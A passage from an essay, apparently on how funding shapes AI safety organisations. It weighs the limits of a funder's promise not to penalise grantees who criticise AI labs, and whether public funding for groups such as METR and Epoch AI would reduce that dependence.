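A written promise would take almost no effort, and Open Philanthropy has had plenty of time to consider one, since it published the post *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* in March 2018. Muehlhauser's public encouragement to criticise the labs was helpful, but it wasn't a commitment in a grant agreement. Even a formal promise would be hard to enforce, since a funder can turn down a renewal for many legitimate reasons and often doesn't say which applied. The promise would mean more if a rejected grantee could get the reasons in writing and ask someone outside the AI team to review them, but that would take staff time, which Coefficient Giving is short of.

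**Public funding** would be the most direct way to reduce dependence on Coefficient Giving. METR already gets some, and Epoch AI has a relationship with a British government department. But governments have preferences as well. An AI safety group that relied on the US government in October 2025 would have depended on an administration whose adviser called such groups an "industrial complex". The British government works with Anthropic, and White's letter to the MPs praised the partnership. Public money also doesn't give anyone access to a company's files. The MPs who asked about METR's report don't depend on Coefficient Giving, and Anthropic still turned them down.
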